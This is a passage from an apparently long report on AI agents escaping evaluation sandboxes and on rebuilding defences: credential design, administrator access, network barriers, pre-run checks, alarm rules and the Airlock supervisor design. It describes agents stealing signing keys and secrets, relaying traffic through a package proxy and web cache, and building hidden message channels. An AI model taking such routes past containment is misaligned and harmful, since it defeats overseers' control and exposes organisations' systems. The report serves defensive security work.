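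However, Verizon reports that attackers who used AI to develop malware mostly applied it to familiar techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it studied involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. This suggests that AI at first made the usual routes easier rather than opening new ones. If so, the human record would remain a fair guide. But Verizon studied people directing AI towards their own ends, and its data stop in late 2025, before the escapes at Trail of Bits and OpenAI.

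Agents may also have different goals from criminals, and an attacker's route depends partly on its goal. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 59% of cloud compromises, and stolen logins are a convenient way to reach data. OpenAI's agents first sought files and internet access for their tasks, which led them to a package proxy that an ordinary thief might have ignored.

AI evaluators could eventually produce better statistics than the security companies, because they can record every run, including those in which nothing escapes. Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 and AISI's of ten out of 122 both include the total number of runs, and breach counts have no such total. But neither figure is broken down by layer. To do that, evaluators would have to record which barriers each agent tried to get past and which held.

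## Can the management layer be made strong enough?

Since July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have rebuilt parts of their management layers. They could draw on cloud companies' older defences, which make stolen credentials less useful and give administrators fewer powers. Protection against an agent that attacks the shared services around its sandbox is newer, and much of it is unfinished.

### Credentials that are harder to steal and less useful to a thief

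In November 2019, a few months after the Capital One breach became public, Amazon introduced a second version of its metadata service, called IMDSv2. In the first version, a program could get credentials just by requesting the right address. IMDSv2 requires the program to first get a session token with a different type of request, then attach that token to every later request. A program on the machine can do this easily, but an outsider exploiting server-side request forgery often controls only the address that the website requests, and so cannot make the website get the token or attach it.

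Session tokens offer little protection against anyone who can run code on the machine, as with AgentCore. The older version of the service also keeps working on any machine where the owner has not disabled it. If a sandbox needs no cloud credentials, it is safer to block the service entirely, as on METR's platform.

Workloads that do need credentials can get them without storing a permanent key:

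1. The orchestrator gives the workload a signed statement of which job it is. The statement soon expires.
2. The workload presents the statement to a credential service, which checks the signature and looks up what that job may do.
3. The service returns a credential that lasts for minutes or hours and covers only that job.

Hawk's token broker works in a similar way. Short lifetimes would have stopped thieves from using credentials long after they leaked, as happened with years-old passwords in the Snowflake thefts. The thief who took METR's key used it for three weeks, although the dashboard was open for only several days. If the key had expired after an hour, the thief would have lost access within an hour of METR closing the dashboard. While the dashboard was open, though, the thief could have kept collecting new keys.

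The service that issues the credentials then becomes a more valuable target. Storm-0558 and OpenAI's agents both stole signing keys, which let them create their own credentials no matter how briefly credentials normally lasted.

Giving each run its own credential also lets responders see which run did what and revoke one run's access without stopping the rest. But OpenAI's agents built a second message board after the company removed their shared credential, because they could still write to Artifactory. Separate credentials isolate runs only if the service also stops them from sharing files.

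### Removing the administrator's login

An intruder who gains an administrator's access can usually do anything the administrator can. Amazon and Apple have each designed systems in which even their own staff have no general-purpose login to the machines that handle customers' data.

Amazon's version is the Nitro System, which runs its newer virtual machines. Amazon moved the work that Dom0 does in Xen, such as networking and storage, onto separate hardware cards and left a much smaller hypervisor on the main processor. Its engineers maintain the machines through a fixed set of commands, which the system authenticates and logs. According to Amazon, none of these commands lets them read a customer's memory.

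Amazon hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review the design. NCC Group reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. This is useful evidence about the design, but an architecture review cannot rule out mistakes in the finished code or hardware.

Nitro protects customers from Amazon's staff and from anyone who takes over a staff member's account, but not from misuse of the customers' own accounts. The intruder at Code Spaces used the company's own control panel, and the same attack would have worked on Nitro machines. An AI company that rents these machines still has to limit what its own administrators and orchestrator can do.

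Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers have no remote login, and Apple designed them to delete a user's data after answering the request. Apple publishes a record of the software that the servers may run. Before sending a request, the user's device checks a server's cryptographic proof of its software against that record. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.

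Apple also left out general-purpose logging, because engineers often record more than they intend to. Only log entries and measurements in formats that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave a server. This limits how much private data can leak through the logs, and is similar to Lampson's proposal to restrict the format of bills.

An AI evaluator could use fixed formats for routine records such as processor use, but not for everything, because it needs to know what the agent wrote and did. Apple's system protects the user partly by keeping little evidence, but an evaluator needs detailed evidence and has to protect it.

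Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access to Private Cloud Compute, then let anyone inspect the system's software and run it in a virtual test environment. It offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws. Outsiders can therefore check more than a design document, but they may not have examined every release closely.

### Network barriers that do not depend on each other

In July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked direct connections but allowed agents to contact Artifactory, which they used to reach the internet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the general lesson that an agent that takes over a permitted service can reach whatever that service can. GitLab, which sells software development tools, recommends treating every internal service that untrusted code can contact as if it were exposed to the internet.

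For a package proxy, GitLab suggests blocking the administrative functions that a program installing packages never needs, and letting the proxy contact only the registries it serves. The second measure would have been more useful in July, because agents could still have made Artifactory forward requests, but only to package registries. The proxy's normal traffic is also repetitive, so an alarm for long connections or large outgoing transfers should produce fewer false positives than it would elsewhere.

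OpenAI's redesign puts one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster. Technical controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries. This addresses what happened on 19 July, when agents created their own load balancers.

Two barriers do not help if both permit the same vulnerable service. OpenAI says high-risk workloads may not reach the internet, directly or through another system, except through a cached internet service for specific tasks. OpenAI already had a filtered web cache before the incident, and in May agents used it to set up a relay on Hugging Face. The new arrangement will be safer only if the cache enforces much tighter limits, such as refusing any request that could change something on another site.

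Anthropic had already set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April 2026. But it acknowledges that the effort failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by other companies. The open connection was at Irregular, so Anthropic's network rules could not close it.

### Checking the boundary before and during a run

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox before each evaluation. By default, the sandbox should be able to contact only the model, and the keys for the model should stay outside the sandbox. The tester should also ask the model to look for a way out, under close supervision and without internet access. If the model finds one, it should stop and report it. A simple attempt to contact an outside address would have revealed the open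 connection at Irregular.

Testers must also check that the task can be solved, since agents often look for workarounds when it can't. They should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access, which is what Anthropic's earlier prompts said.

There is some evidence that AI models can cheaply find mistakes in a management layer. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of AISI's research platform. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this route. They fixed the problem, which also affected the real platform.

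Asking models to read the source code was less efficient. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many exaggerated the flaw or described one that could not be exploited, so experienced engineers had to sort through them. Letting an agent try the attack gave clearer results, because the agent either reached the data or did not.

The same exercise tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities. So a company that buys an alarm system still needs to attack its own network to find out whether the alarms work.

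Anthropic has also built an automated classifier that checks each action, before it runs, for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. This should prevent more harm than reviewing transcripts months later, as long as the classifier detects such actions.

### Who can stop a run

OpenAI's June alarm did not stop the run because the people who read it decided that the run could continue. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of models' reasoning finds something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

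Under the new rule, the June run should have stopped because the alarm was correct, even if nobody yet understood what the agents were doing. On 19 July an alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, and agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43. Allowing an hour for notification and review, the rule would have led to a pause by 13:03, 100 minutes before the theft. However, both alarms came from security tools, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule only for alerts about models' reasoning.

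The rule also depends on people not dismissing correct alarms. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments, which kept those environments in use longer. OpenAI is working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

### What the three organisations have finished

OpenAI lists its security measures under the heading "Changes made", but describes many of them as still in progress. Anthropic wrote its account at the end of August. AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) on 1 October, after completing the first phase of its work with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

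| Organisation | In place when it reported | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtual machines for high-risk code; two layers of network isolation; wider monitoring of models' reasoning; staff with authority to end experiments | Securing or replacing the remaining shared services; continuous automated attacks on its own defences; tools to stop evaluations across the company |
| Anthropic | Real-time blocking in its cyber evaluations; stronger isolation for high-risk ones; rules for outside testers | Fixing the sandbox misconfigurations it found; reviewing training environments that were still paused; stopping staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection |
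| AISI | Tighter internet controls; real-time monitoring; reassessed evaluation designs | Later phases of the security work |

The most important item in OpenAI's unfinished column is the work on shared services, because its agents escaped through one. These descriptions of defences come from the organisations themselves, and a measure that exists may still have gaps.

Anthropic has published one encouraging result from running automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that used its sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited various misconfigurations, but none of these exploits compromised systems outside the sandbox.

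### Airlock's separate virtual machine

Most of these changes still rely on the software that runs the sandbox. If an agent takes over the host machine, it may be able to switch off the monitor or alter the monitor's records. *Airlock*, a design published in November 2026 by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, is meant to keep the controls working even then.

Airlock puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. Both are confidential virtual machines, which means the processor and its firmware protect their memory from the host's operating system and hypervisor. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. It has one channel for network requests and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's machine.

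Suppose the agent wants to use an online service that requires a key:

1. The agent makes the request with a fake key.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy.
3. It records the new connection in a ledger outside the device, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones.
4. It opens the connection, replaces the fake key with the real one and passes on the reply.

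An agent that gained full control of its own virtual machine would still have only the fake key and the two channels. If it also took over the supervisor's machine, it would get the real keys and could forge later records, but it could not rewrite those already in the ledger. It could hide at most the last few seconds of some activity, such as file access, but not new encrypted web connections, which cannot open until the ledger has recorded them.

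No processor with the required Arm security features was on sale, so the researchers imitated them in software on a small development board. They ran 12 agent tasks six times in each configuration, without checking whether the answers were correct.

| Configuration | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| Supervisor and agent in one virtual machine | 85.7 seconds |
| Airlock without the external ledger | 91.4 seconds |
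| Airlock with the external ledger | 95.0 seconds |

The full system took about 11% longer. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the AI model, which hid a larger slowdown in local work. Without the ledger, local work took 33% longer, increasing from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. The channel between the two virtual machines also carried 51–70% less data per second than an ordinary connection inside one machine, so tasks that move a lot of data would slow down more than these averages suggest.

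The researchers expect lower overhead on real hardware. Their board is less useful for judging security because it lacks the hardware protection the design depends on.

Airlock's guarantees also depend on the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine working correctly, and on the user choosing the right policy. The design does not cover physical attacks or eliminate covert channels, and it cannot stop an agent from misusing a service that the policy allows.

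That last exclusion matters because, if OpenAI had used Airlock with a policy that permitted Artifactory, agents could still have sent malicious requests to Artifactory and got online through it. The ledger would have kept a record of the connections, but Airlock would not have fixed the proxy. Airlock also would not have closed the connection at Irregular if the policy had mistakenly allowed internet access.

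### Is every safeguard one more thing that can fail?

Critics of adding safeguards can point to cases in this report. OpenAI introduced its package proxy partly to reduce direct contact with the internet. The vulnerable part of ingress-nginx was a checker meant to catch errors. OMI collected logs. Each safeguard gave intruders a new component to attack, and protecting it with another safeguard seems only to move the problem.

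The objection is right that more safeguards do not always mean more security. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting past an existing barrier, and an operator adds a second one that would independently stop nine out of ten agents that got past the first. The chance of getting past both falls to 1%. But the second barrier may itself contain a flaw that lets the agent bypass both. If the chance of that is 3%, the total risk is about 4%, still much lower than 10%. If the chance of such a flaw is above roughly 9%, the operator would have been safer without the second barrier.

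The danger of a compromised safeguard depends mainly on what the safeguard can do. If a firewall can only block traffic and holds no useful credentials, an agent that takes it over is roughly where it would have been without the firewall. An agent that takes over a proxy with internet access gains that access. The ingress-nginx controller could read every Secret in the cluster, so a flaw in its checker was especially dangerous.

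An operator therefore takes little risk by adding barriers that refuse requests, but should be much more careful about adding services that act on an agent's behalf. Some of these services are unavoidable, but the operator can make them safer by splitting up their powers, so that the service that fetches packages does not also issue credentials or store images that other machines will run.

The calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Two barriers that run on the same kernel, or that the same administrator account can switch off, may fail together. OpenAI's credential store held credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so agents that broke into the store could also have threatened the monitoring. Keeping those credentials elsewhere would have made the two defences more independent without adding new software.

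Anderson's answer to the regress was a mechanism small enough to test completely. Airlock only partly meets this standard. The researchers added about 12,600 lines of code, but the trusted part also includes a Linux kernel, OpenShell (the existing agent software that supplies the supervisor) and the processor's firmware, which together are far too much to analyse completely. Airlock's advantage is the narrow connection between the agent and the supervisor. Murray and colleagues thought the narrowness of such connections mattered more than the number of lines of code.

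For larger systems, repeated testing has to replace complete analysis. Charnock and colleagues recommend that AI companies give outside assessors access similar to that of employees, so the assessors can try to bypass agents' restrictions and see whether staff respond to alarms. They want this testing to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

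Outside assessment replaces trust in a safeguard's design with evidence from people who have tried to defeat it and who do not have to defend the company's earlier decisions. Assessors can miss flaws too, so this does not end the regress. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to such assessments.

### The cost in speed and convenience

These defences have slowed research. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and some higher-risk training for several weeks. In its earlier security effort, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, so the disruption was largely temporary. Monitoring, checks before every evaluation and outside assessments will keep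 taking staff time.

Tighter limits can also make a test less informative. AISI had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and an agent without it may seem less dangerous than it is. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building finer controls that should keep some realism. Simulated websites and stored packages can replace some of what agents would find online, but somebody has to build and update them.

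Babcock and colleagues predicted in 2017 that researchers would disable protections that got in the way of their work. The safe configuration therefore has to be the easiest to use, and operators need to know when somebody has chosen another. OpenAI's 30-minute rule will face the same pressure, because researchers will want a less sensitive monitor if false alarms keep interrupting long experiments.
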